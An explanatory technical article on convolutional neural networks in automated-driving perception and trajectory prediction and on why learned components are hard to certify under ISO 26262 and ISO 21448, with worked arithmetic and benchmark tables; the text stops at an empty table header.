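# Convolutional neural networks in automated driving and the difficulty of certifying them

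## Neural networks, driving automation and the ASIL scale

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a trained function that applies the same small learned filters across an image, layer after layer. Carmakers use CNNs to find vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights in camera images, and in some designs a network also helps to choose the path, steering or braking. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian can cause a death. The car industry's common standard for electronics and software whose failure can kill is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and its strictest grade is ASIL D. The standard's methods were developed for software that people write line by line from a specification. A CNN's filters are instead learned through training, which is why it is so hard to certify.

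A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Each unit of the network takes some input numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by its own weight, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f, for instance one that replaces every negative value with zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The first layer of units processes the pixel values of the image, each later layer processes the results of the one before, and the last layer outputs the answer, such as a score of 0.93 for "pedestrian" in one patch of the picture. To train the network, developers start with random weights, run it on images that people have labelled, and measure how far each output is from its label. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After repeating this over a very large number of images, developers freeze the weights,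 often millions of them, and install the network in the car, where it normally stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version.

Discussions of "deterministic" AI in cars often confuse repeatability, correctness and the existence of a specification. A frozen network is repeatable, at least in principle, because it gives the same output every time it processes the same image. That output can still be wrong, and a network can miss the same pedestrian in the same image every time. Judging whether an output is correct requires a specification that defines the right output.

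### From the camera to the brakes

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a consultation paper from the US vehicle safety regulator, divides automated driving into four functions: sensing, perception, planning and control. Planning includes both working out what the traffic is doing and deciding how to respond. It helps to treat these as separate steps, which makes a chain of five.

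Suppose a woman is walking towards the kerb 30 metres ahead of the car. In the sensing stage, the camera records the scene, perhaps together with radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Object recognition turns the pixels into an entry such as "pedestrian, 30 metres, slightly to the right". Situation assessment combines that entry with her movement and the layout of the road, and predicts that she will be in the lane in two seconds. Planning selects a response, here a firm stop, and control converts it into brake pressure.

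Each step works from the output of the step before it. If object recognition wrongly reports an empty road, even a flawless planner and flawless brakes will act as if the road were empty. CNNs are used mostly for object recognition, near the start of the chain, so their errors can affect every later step. Developers train an end-to-end network as one piece, from sensor data to a path or control command. Such a network covers several steps at once and may not produce an intermediate list of objects for an engineer to check.

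### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

The harm a recognition error can do depends a great deal on whether a human is watching the road. The usual levels of driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. At Level 1 a system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels the human driver supervises and must step in at once if something goes wrong. These levels are called driver assistance, and their features leave the driver with much the same responsibilities as in a car without them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

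At Levels 3 to 5, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a supervising driver. A Level 3 system may prompt a person to take over, and that person has to be ready to respond but need not watch the road in the meantime. A Level 4 system brings the car to a safe stop by itself if nobody responds. A Level 5 system would work wherever and whenever a human could drive.

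Below Level 5, every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. A robotaxi's ODD might consist of certain streets in one city, at up to 60 km/h, without snow. The ODD limits what the makers have to show for certification. If the car will not drive in snow, they need no evidence about driving in snow. They still have a lot to show, because even dry city streets by day produce an endless variety of images.

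### From a hazard to an ASIL

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which leaves room for some risk. The work begins before anyone has settled on a design. Analysts list the hazards that a malfunction could create at the level of the whole vehicle, pair each hazard with the driving situations in which it might occur, and rate each pair on three scales. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce the scales and apply them to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane:

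- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, which covers fatal injuries and life-threatening ones where survival is uncertain.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Becker and colleagues give E4 to situations that take up more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable. It concerns whether the people involved could still avoid the harm by reacting in time, and those people include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver.

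None of the three scales rates how likely the malfunction itself is. The analysts assume that it happens and ask how bad that would be. They then look up the result, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), in a fixed table. For severity S3 the table reads:

| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality control is enough and the safety process adds no requirements. Every entry is one level lower at S2 than at S3, and two levels lower at S1, but never below QM. ASIL D therefore applies only when all three ratings are at their maximum.

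One hazard for an ADS driving unsupervised through a city at 50 km/h is that it fails to react to a pedestrian in its path. An analyst might rate this hazard S3 because a collision at that speed can kill, E4 because pedestrians are on or near city streets for a large part of the driving time, and C3 because no driver is there to brake and the pedestrian may not be able to jump clear. In the table, this combination is ASIL D. If the same car had an attentive driver with a foot near the brake, the analyst might lower controllability to C2, which would give ASIL C.

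These ratings are illustrative, and an actual team could dispute any of them. Exposure is the most open to dispute, because it depends in part on how narrowly the team defines the driving situation. "Driving where pedestrians are about" is plainly E4 in a city, but "driving with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van" takes up far less of the time, and an analyst who used that description could arrive at E2 and hence ASIL B. For controllability, Becker and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 has no clear guidance on highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals. They chose the most cautious rating, C3, for everything at Levels 4 and 5.

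They assessed five hazards in 48 driving situations and, following the standard, gave each hazard the highest ASIL it reached in any situation. Four of the five, including an unexpected loss of lane centering, were rated ASIL B with an engaged driver and ASIL D with a disengaged driver or an ADS. The fifth, steering too far, was ASIL D at every level of automation, presumably because even an alert driver has too little time to correct it.

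The case of the disengaged driver is included because people misuse driver assistance. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker et al., 2018) cites simulator experiments in which less than an hour of automated driving lengthened drivers' braking reactions by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 11 to 21 metres in that time. So a Level 2 car whose design does not keep the driver attentive can have the same ASIL as a car with no driver, even though its maker would describe its network as mere assistance.

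From each hazard the analysts derive a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement that carries the hazard's ASIL. A goal that covers several hazards takes the highest ASIL among them. Brewer and colleagues say that a safety goal should describe what the vehicle must achieve without specifying the technology. For the city car it might read "avoid collisions with pedestrians in the vehicle's path (ASIL D)". Cameras and CNNs come in later, as one particular design's means of reaching the goal, and they inherit the ASIL along with the requirements.

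### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

The hazard analysis above concerns only malfunctions. The scope statement of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and expressly excludes their nominal performance. Malfunctions come from either random hardware faults or systematic faults. Random hardware faults are physical failures that occur at unpredictable times, such as a flipped memory bit. Systematic faults are defects introduced during design or development, so every copy of the product has them.

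A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of functional insufficiency under the standard: inadequate technical capability, such as poor sensor performance, and gaps in the specification. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition exposes it. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse.

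A camera problem can fall under either standard. If a loose connector interrupts the link between the camera and the computer, so that the computer steers using incomplete road data, something has malfunctioned and ISO 26262 applies. If low sun shines into the lens and washes out a pedestrian, every part is working as intended, but the camera and the recognition software are not good enough for that light, so ISO 21448 applies.

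SOTIF engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the system handles them safely and by whether anyone knows about them. They must address known unsafe scenarios, for example with a better sensor or a narrower ODD. They have to find unknown unsafe ones first, through analysis, simulation and driving, and do not expect to find them all.

When a CNN misreads a clear image on healthy hardware, the error seems to fall mostly under SOTIF (ISO 21448), since the network computed exactly what its weights dictate. But one could also argue that the developers chose their training images badly and so built a defect into every copy, which sounds like a systematic fault under ISO 26262. The classification matters in practice because ISO 26262 assigns ASILs and ISO 21448 does not. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) observed that the draft SOTIF standard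 worked through hazard analysis and vehicle testing and had no software requirements comparable to those in ISO 26262. One safety goal can still serve under both standards. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, addresses AI in road vehicles directly and is meant for use alongside the other two.

### The V model

Engineers draw the process that leads from the safety goal to the finished software as a letter V. On the left side, they refine the safety goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software. At each step they check that the more detailed requirements still meet the ones above them. At the bottom they build the parts. On the right side, they test single units, then larger and larger assemblies, then the whole vehicle, each time against the requirements at the same height on the left.

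For the city car, the safety goal might be to avoid collisions with pedestrians in its path. The functional requirement that follows is to detect such a pedestrian early enough to stop. The technical requirement defines "early enough" as a distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 14 metres to stop. If the brakes engage half a second after the pedestrian appears, the car travels another 7 metres first. The system must therefore be able to recognise a pedestrian from at least 21 metres away. These figures are illustrative, and a wet road would require a longer distance. Under the software requirement, the recognition software must report every pedestrian who appears in the image within 21 metres.

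An engineer can verify every step down to that last one by hand. The last one contains the word "pedestrian", which the next refinement would have to define in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and cite evidence that rules capture human categories of this kind only in part, so that people also need examples. This is why developers train a network for the task. However, the training images do not replace a specification, which would have to cover every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. The images are only a sample of those inputs, and nothing guarantees that they are representative of the street.

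A second problem at the bottom of the V is that a reviewer cannot follow why the car brakes by reading a CNN's weights, as they could by reading hand-written code. A CNN has millions of weights, and none has a meaning on its own that a person could approve or reject.

For software, an ASIL specifies how rigorous development must be, not a measured error rate. Salay and Czarnecki describe the principle behind the standard as a belief that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The engineers then set out the hazards, the requirements and the results of their checks in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use. When code is written by hand, this argument can trace each hazard to the instruction that prevents it. That isn't possible with a CNN, because nobody can write out the requirement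 in full or read the function the network has learned. This leaves open what evidence could show that a learned component meets an ASIL D safety goal.

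## How a convolutional network finds objects in camera images

A camera image reaches the car's computer as a grid of numbers. In a grey image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A CNN turns these numbers into a list of objects and their positions through a series of steps, each consisting of arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

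### Convolution, layer by layer

Take a strip of the image where a bright wall meets a pedestrian's dark coat, and a 3×3 filter, which is a grid of nine weights:

```
image strip                     filter
200  200  200   40   40         1   0  −1
200  200  200   40   40         1   0  −1
200  200  200   40   40         1   0  −1
```

The computer lays the filter over the first three columns, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Each row gives 200 − 200 = 0, so the total is 0. It then moves the filter one pixel to the right, where each row gives 200 − 40 = 160 and the total is 480. Moving it another pixel to the right gives 480 again. So this filter produces a large number where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and zero where the brightness is uniform.

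Next the computer adds a constant (the bias) and applies the activation function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. With a bias of −100, the three results become 0, 380 and 380. On the far side of the coat, where dark meets bright, the filter gives −480, which becomes 0, so the network needs a different filter to detect such edges. The activation function also makes it worthwhile to stack layers. Without it, two 3×3 convolutions in a row could do no more than a single 5×5 convolution.

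The grid of results from one filter is a feature map. Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, write the whole operation in one line:

new map = φ(M ∗ w + b)

Here M is the stack of maps from the previous layer, w the filter, b the bias, ∗ the sliding multiplication and φ the activation function. Before deep learning, engineers designed image features such as edge detectors by hand.

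A filter covers all the maps of the previous layer at once. If that layer produced 64 maps, or channels, one 3×3 filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. A layer that produces 128 new maps has 128 such filters, so it has 576 × 128 = 73,728 weights, plus 128 biases. This number does not depend on the size of the image, because each filter uses the same weights everywhere. If every output instead had its own weight for every input, a layer with 100 × 100 input and output maps would need about 819 billion weights.

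Weight sharing also means that when a pedestrian moves across the image, the filter responses move with her and otherwise stay much the same, so the training images do not need to show pedestrians in every possible position.

One 3×3 filter covers too little of the image to recognise a person. But a value in the second layer depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer values, and therefore on 5×5 pixels. This area is the receptive field, and after n layers it measures 2n + 1 pixels on each side. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a woman 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away appears 1,000 × 1.7 / 30 ≈ 57 pixels tall, and the receptive field would reach that size only after 28 layers. Designers reduce the number of layers needed by moving the filters two steps at a time, which halves the width and height of the map at each layer. The receptive field then grows from 3 to 7, 15, 31 and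 63 pixels, so five layers are enough.

Early layers typically respond to edges, and later ones to textures and parts such as wheels or legs, although training does not guarantee this order. The map loses detail as it shrinks. After five halvings, each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, and the woman is less than two cells tall. Detectors therefore usually combine maps of several sizes, using finer ones for small or distant objects and coarser ones for large objects nearby.

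### From feature maps to boxes

The backbone is the part of the network that produces the feature maps. A few further layers, called the detection head, turn the maps into boxes. In the classic design, every cell of the map has several preset boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors. A map of 120 × 68 cells with six anchors per cell has 48,960 candidate boxes, almost all of which contain only background.

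For each candidate, the head outputs a score for every class, such as car, pedestrian, cyclist or background. It also outputs four numbers that adjust the box to fit the object, a step called box regression. Suppose an anchor is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, and the four outputs are 0.10, −0.04, 0.05 and 0.13. The first two shift the centre by those fractions of the anchor's width and height, here 2 pixels right and 2 up. The other two rescale the box exponentially, to a width of 20 × e^0.05 ≈ 21 pixels and a height of 50 × e^0.13 ≈ 57.

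To train the head, the developers need a measure of how well two boxes agree. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose a person has drawn a box of 20 × 60 pixels around a pedestrian, and the network's box is the same size but lies 5 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The shared area is 15 × 50 = 750 and the total area is 1,200 + 1,200 − 750 = 1,650, so the IoU is about 0.45. Many tests require at least 0.5, so they would count the pedestrian as missed and the box as a false alarm, though a planner could probably have used the box.

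During training, candidates that overlap a labelled object well enough must learn its class and position, and the others must learn "background". The quantity that training reduces, the loss, adds the two kinds of error:

loss = classification error + λ × box error

The classification error is typically −ln p, where p is the score for the correct class. A pedestrian with a score of 0.93 adds 0.07 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.10 adds 2.3. The box error measures how far the four adjustments are from the correct ones, and the developers choose λ to balance the two terms. The formula doesn't represent the safety goal, so unless the developers add their own weights, an error on a parked car across the street can count as much as an error on a child in front of the bumper. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises standard training objectives for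 this reason, since only some perception errors are dangerous.

A trained head usually places several overlapping boxes on the same object. A short program removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit such as 0.5, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. When two pedestrians walk close together and one partly hides the other, their boxes may overlap by more than the limit, and the program then deletes one box even though the network had found both pedestrians. An engineer can foresee this error by reading the program, but can't foresee errors inside the network that way.

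### One stage, two stages, or every pixel

A one-stage detector scores and adjusts all the candidates in a single pass. A two-stage detector first picks out a few hundred or a few thousand regions that seem likely to contain an object, and then a second set of layers classifies each region and refines its box. The second stage has traditionally helped with small and crowded objects, but it takes time and cannot recover an object that the first stage missed.

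SSD, an early one-stage detector, is still used as a reference. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) included it in a set of standard tests for car computers, as an example of the CNNs in driver assistance. They trained it on synthetic street scenes at 3840 × 2160 pixels, and the original anchors did not suit images of that size. Rescaling the anchors raised the mean average precision, an accuracy score explained below, from 0.648 to 0.665. Adding a feature map and using larger filters in the head raised it to 0.714. What a detector can find therefore depends partly on settings that people choose before training, and a reviewer can at least ask why they chose them.

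Boxes are not useful for some things, such as a curving road, because the box would contain most of the image. For these, developers use segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel, about 8.3 million of them in an image of the size just mentioned. Such a network first shrinks the maps to gather context, then enlarges them to recover sharp outlines. Semantic segmentation shows which pixels belong to pedestrians but does not separate one pedestrian from the next, as instance segmentation does. Many cars need both boxes for road users and pixel classes for the road surface and lane markings.

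### Several cameras and a view from above

Boxes in the image are measured in pixels, but the planner needs distances in metres, and a single image does not determine how far away an object is. In the camera described above, an adult of 1.7 metres at 30 metres and a child of 1.13 metres at 20 metres both appear 57 pixels tall. A network can learn other cues, such as body proportions or the point where the feet meet the road, but the result is still an estimate. *TaCarla* (2026), a dataset for training driving systems, comes with a detector in two versions. The camera-only version made larger errors than the one with lidar because depth is hard to estimate from images.

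When a car has several cameras, half of a truck alongside it may be in one image and half in the next. Current systems solve this by merging the images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car as if seen from above. The backbone first processes each image separately with the same weights. Designers then use two main methods to transfer the features from the images to the grid.

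One way is to start with the image and have the network estimate how likely various distances are for each position in a feature map, perhaps 0.7 for 30 metres and 0.2 for 32. The computer then copies each position's features into the grid cells along its line of sight, weighted by those estimates.

The other way begins with the grid. For each cell, the computer calculates where that cell would appear in each image and collects the features there. A point x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears f·x/z pixels from the middle of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 2 metres to the right and 30 metres ahead appears about 67 pixels right of the middle. BEVFormer, the detector that Shojaei and colleagues chose to represent Level 3 and above, uses this approach. It also learns which image positions around the calculated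 one to use, and it reuses information from earlier moments. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026) compares the two approaches for marking which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Switching from the first approach to this one raised the IoU from 24.0% to 27.1%.

Both approaches rely on knowing exactly where each camera points. If a camera is turned by one degree, the estimated position of a pedestrian 30 metres away is off by half a metre, roughly the width of a person. Engineers can specify and test a camera's alignment like any other mechanical property, but they have no such specification for the distance estimate, which is learned.

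Once the features are in the grid, further layers and a detection head work much as they do on a single image. The output is a list of three-dimensional boxes, each with a position, length, width, height, heading and usually a speed.

### The score threshold

The list still contains thousands of boxes with low scores, so an engineer has to choose a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. The table below uses invented figures for a detector tested on images that contain 1,000 pedestrians.

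| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 5 | 70% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 860 | 140 | 30 | 86% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 930 | 70 | 120 | 93% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 970 | 30 | 400 | 97% | 71% |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the misses by nine tenths and multiplies the false alarms by 80. False alarms are a safety risk too, because a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. In practice, the detector misses some pedestrians even at the lowest threshold, because it produces no usable box for them.

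The threshold is one of the few numbers in a detector that a person sets directly, but it only selects a row of the table, and training determines the rows. The scores are also not reliable probabilities. Boxes with a score of 0.9 may be wrong more than 10% of the time, especially on images unlike the training data.

### Mean average precision

Researchers compare detectors by their mean average precision (mAP), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. For each class, they lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, which is the average precision. The mAP is the mean of these values over all classes. It is a sensible way to rank detectors, but because it summarizes performance over all thresholds, it does not show how well a detector performs at the single threshold used in the car.

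The mAP also does not show which objects a detector missed. Two detectors that each miss 70 of the 1,000 pedestrians above could have the same mAP even if one misses only people more than 80 metres away and the other misses 20 people within 21 metres, the distance from which the city car of the previous section has to brake. The mAP could also be the same whether 20 misses are 20 different people in one image each or one person in 20 consecutive images.

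Detection is much less accurate at long range. On 1,253 recorded drives, *Foundation4D* reached a mAP of 38.0% for five common classes, including cars and people. Its mAP was 52.2% within 64 metres and 11.2% between 108 and 200 metres. With the braking and delay assumed earlier for the city car, a car at 130 km/h needs about 111 metres to stop. On a motorway, the detector must therefore find a stationary vehicle at the range where it is least accurate, though a real car might also have radar or lidar for this.

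Even a correct detection can be wrong in a dangerous direction. Suppose a truck ahead occupies the stretch from 20 to 30 metres. One detector places it at 18 to 28 metres, another at 22 to 32. Ignoring the width, both have an IoU of 8/12 = 0.67. But the second detector tells the planner that it has two metres more than it does. To separate such cases, Liao and colleagues give the parts of an object nearer to the car more weight when they compute the overlap. Each point counts in proportion to

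(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

For the truck, with α = 1, the detector that errs on the near side scores 0.69 and the other 0.64.

They also devised a stricter score that checks whether each predicted box covers the object and places no visible part of it too far away. In simulated driving, detectors with a higher mAP tended to have fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.93 for the team's safety score combined with a standard one. The team was testing its own measure, and results from a simulator may not hold on real roads. Still, the comparison suggests that a carmaker who picks the detector with the best mAP may not be picking the safest one.

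### Transformers and the current benchmark results

Over the last few years a different kind of network, the transformer, has taken over much of the research on driving perception. It cuts the image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. Each layer then mixes information between patches through an operation called attention:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are three versions of the patch descriptions, each computed with learned weights, and d is the length of the lists in K. QKᵀ gives a score for how relevant each patch is to every other, softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the result is a blend of V in those shares. Attention can combine patches from opposite ends of the image in proportions that depend on what the image contains, whereas a CNN filter combines neighbours with the same fixed weights everywhere.

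This range requires a lot of computation. An image of 1036 × 1036 pixels, split into patches of 14 × 14, has 5,476 patches and about 30 million pairs of patches. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies the number of pairs by 16. The Swin transformer reduces the computation by restricting attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer.

The most common public test for camera detectors is nuScenes, which contains about five and a half hours of driving recorded with six cameras and other sensors. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, measured on the ground. The mean average precision (mAP) is averaged over four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten object classes. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to the mAP and half to five kinds of error in the detected objects. All results below use only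 cameras and come from the benchmark's 150 validation scenes.

| Detector | Backbone | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseBEV | convolutional (ResNet101) | 50.1 | 59.2 |
| RoPETR | convolutional (VoV-99) | 52.9 | 61.4 |
| RayDN, general pretraining | transformer (ViT-L) | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| GeoUP, August 2026 | transformer (ViT-L) | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| GeoUP, trained on several datasets | transformer (ViT-L) | 59.2 | 65.3 |
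| *Foundation4D*, October 2026 | transformer (ViT-L) | 60.9 | 66.5 |

*Foundation4D*, which had the best result, processes the test scenes in windows of eight images per camera, half a second apart, so its answer for one moment can draw on images from up to 3.5 seconds later, which a car in traffic would not yet have. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GeoUP, which uses only present and past images. When NVIDIA's team ran the published version of GeoUP, they measured 56.5 mAP and 63.0 NDS, a little below the originally reported scores. For the objects it found, GeoUP's average position error was about half a metre.

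Transformers have the best scores in the table, but their architecture may not be the only reason. In the third row, RayDN used a transformer that had learned from general images and did no better than SparseBEV with its convolutional backbone. The transformers at the bottom had first learned to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from several images, and Xu and colleagues credit this earlier training for much of the gain. *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports 57.1 mAP and 64.1 NDS with a convolutional backbone. It used images with four times as many pixels as GeoUP's, so the two results are not directly comparable, but convolutional networks are evidently not far behind.

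### Where convolutions remain

*Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU*, by Abdul Majeed, Meribout and colleagues (2026), goes further than the other evidence supports in calling Swin the de facto standard backbone for driving perception. All three reference networks in the tests by Shojaei and colleagues have a convolutional ResNet50 backbone, including BEVFormer, which adds attention only afterwards to merge the camera views. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the official page for those tests, still listed the same three in June 2026. The detector for *TaCarla* has no transformer.

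Mixed designs like BEVFormer are common, with convolutions for local detail and attention for wider context. One reason to combine them, according to *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), is that transformers lack CNNs' built-in preference for local patterns and may do worse when training data are scarce. Horizon's *Benchmark of Model Performance*, a list of example networks for the company's driving chips, also includes convolutional backbones paired with transformer-style detectors. One of these pairs reaches about 30 mAP on nuScenes, half the research record. Example networks are not products, but the gap suggests that research results may not reflect the performance of cars on the road.

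Hardware is one reason for the delay, because many vehicle chips contain accelerators built for convolutions. Abdul Majeed and colleagues found that the accelerator on a common NVIDIA board could not run three standard parts of Swin, so those parts ran on the general graphics processor instead. They replaced the parts with approximations, which lowered the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 2%. The modified network computes a different function, so safety evidence for the original would not automatically apply to it. Shojaei and colleagues also attribute the delay to the long development time of vehicles and the need to verify the safety of any new model.

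### Whether the choice affects verification

The edge filter at the start of this section is a convolution, and it is easy to verify because it has nine weights, a stated purpose and an output that a person can check by hand. The obstacles described earlier, millions of learned weights and no written definition of "pedestrian", come from learning by example, and a transformer has them too. Liao and colleagues, who studied nine detectors of different designs, attribute imperfect predictions to the statistical nature of deep learning in general.

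Most of the small differences between CNNs and vision transformers favour CNNs. An engineer can prove from a CNN's layer sizes alone that pixels outside an output's receptive field do not affect that output. This proof is less useful when the receptive field covers most of the image, as it may in a deep CNN. In a transformer with attention across the whole image, any patch can affect any output. CNNs also tend to be smaller, which helps with mathematical proof. The largest of the three reference networks has 45 million weights, while a ViT-L backbone alone has about 300 million.

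Many newer detectors also work without anchors or duplicate removal. They start from a fixed number of learned "queries", and training matches each labelled object to exactly one of them. This avoids the error in the earlier example, where a pedestrian was deleted as a duplicate. However, the handling of duplicates, which an engineer could previously read as a separate step, is now part of the learned network, which nobody can read.

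## From objects to an understanding of the traffic situation

A list of boxes describes a single instant. The entry "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, 2 metres right of the lane" leaves out whether the pedestrian is walking or standing, whether a signal gives them the right of way, and where they will be when the car arrives. Before the planner can act, other software has to track the pedestrian, relate their position to the lanes and signals, and predict where they will go. Developers can write these parts by hand or train networks for them. Grigorescu and colleagues point out that developers can also combine the two approaches, for example by having a learned detector feed a conventional path planner.

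### Tracking

A detector might run ten times a second. Each run produces a new list of boxes with no link to the previous list, so a tracker has to match the new boxes to known objects. It estimates where each object should be now from its last position and speed, then pairs the object with the nearest new box of a suitable size. The resulting series of positions is the object's track.

The track also supplies the speed, but simple subtraction won't do. A woman walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 centimetres between two images, while a camera detector may misplace her by half a metre each time. Subtracting one position from the next could give a speed of several metres per second in any direction. Trackers therefore blend each measurement with what they expected. The classic method is the Kalman filter:

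new estimate = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

The filter calculates K, here a number between 0 and 1, from the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. If the tracker predicts that the woman is 2.0 metres from the lane, the detector measures 1.5 metres and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 1.9 metres. A low K smooths out the detector's errors but delays the response if she suddenly starts to run.

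Engineers also have to decide when a track begins and ends. If the tracker waits for three matching detections before it accepts a new object, it filters out many false alarms, but the wait adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. If it keeps a track for a second after the last detection, it can follow a pedestrian who passes behind a parked van. If it mistakenly starts a new track for an object it was already following, it loses the record of that object's past movement.

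### Lanes and signals

Suppose lanes are 3.5 metres wide and our car is in the middle of its lane. A stationary car 1.8 metres wide is in the next lane if its centre is 3.5 metres to the right of ours, but blocks 65 centimetres of our lane if its centre is 2 metres to the right. To tell these cases apart, the software needs the positions of the lanes. Many ADSs store a detailed map for this and work out the car's position by comparing the map with what the sensors detect.

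The software must also match each traffic light to the lane it controls. A camera image may show a green arrow for the left-turn lane and a red light for the straight-ahead lane. Even when the detector reads both correctly, the car can run the red light if the software assigns the arrow to the wrong lane. A map can store which signal applies to which lane, but it becomes outdated when roadworks change the layout.

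Lanes also help with prediction, because a car in a left-turn lane will probably turn left. A system that relies on this rule of thumb still needs a way to handle drivers who do something else.

### Drawing the scene for a CNN

The simplest prediction extends an object's current movement in a straight line. This works for about a second, but on a bend the predicted path soon leaves the road. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) instead drew each road user's surroundings as an image, from which a CNN could learn the features relevant to prediction. They worked at Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG).

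1. For each road user, ordinary software draws a picture of the scene from above. It shows lanes and crossings in different colours, road users as rectangles, and their recent positions as fainter rectangles. At 0.2 metres per pixel, a picture of 300 × 300 pixels covers 60 × 60 metres.
2. A CNN processes this picture as it would a photograph, and can learn to respond to patterns such as a car approaching an occupied crossing. The result is a list of numbers, to which designers can add the road user's measured speed and acceleration.
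3. The last layers turn the list into several possible paths, each with a probability. For three paths of 30 positions each, the output consists of 3 × 30 × 2 coordinates and three probabilities, 183 numbers in all.

Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the recording itself contains the answer a few seconds later.

### Why one average path is not enough

Take a car heading for a traffic island that drivers can pass on either side. In the training data, half of them end up 3 metres to the left of its centre and half 3 metres to the right. If the network may output only one position x, and training minimises the squared error, the average error is

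½(x + 3)² + ½(x − 3)² = x² + 9

The average error is smallest at x = 0, in the middle of the island, where it is 9. Predicting either of the real paths would give an average error of 18. Training therefore leads the network to predict a path through the island, which nobody would drive.

A planner that uses only the average predicted movement can also miss a danger. Suppose the woman at the kerb, 2 metres from the lane, is equally likely to wait or to walk 2.8 metres towards it in the next two seconds. The average prediction is that she walks 1.4 metres, which would leave her 0.6 metres short of the lane. The planner would find no conflict, although there is an even chance that she will be in front of the car.

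A multimodal predictor avoids this by giving several paths. Merely adding outputs is not enough, because training could pull all of them towards the same average. One common solution is to correct only the path that came closest to what happened:

loss = −ln pₖ + α × distance(path k, recorded path)

Here k is the index of the closest path, pₖ is the probability the network gave it, and α balances the two terms. The other paths can still specialise, so in the island example one can go left and another right.

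*Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving on Unstructured Roads* (2024) applied a CNN of this kind to open-pit mines, where there are few lane markings. The average error is the mean distance between the recorded path and the closest predicted path, and the miss rate is roughly the share of cases in which no predicted path was close enough.

| Predicted paths | Average error | Error at the final position | Miss rate |
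|---|---|---|---|
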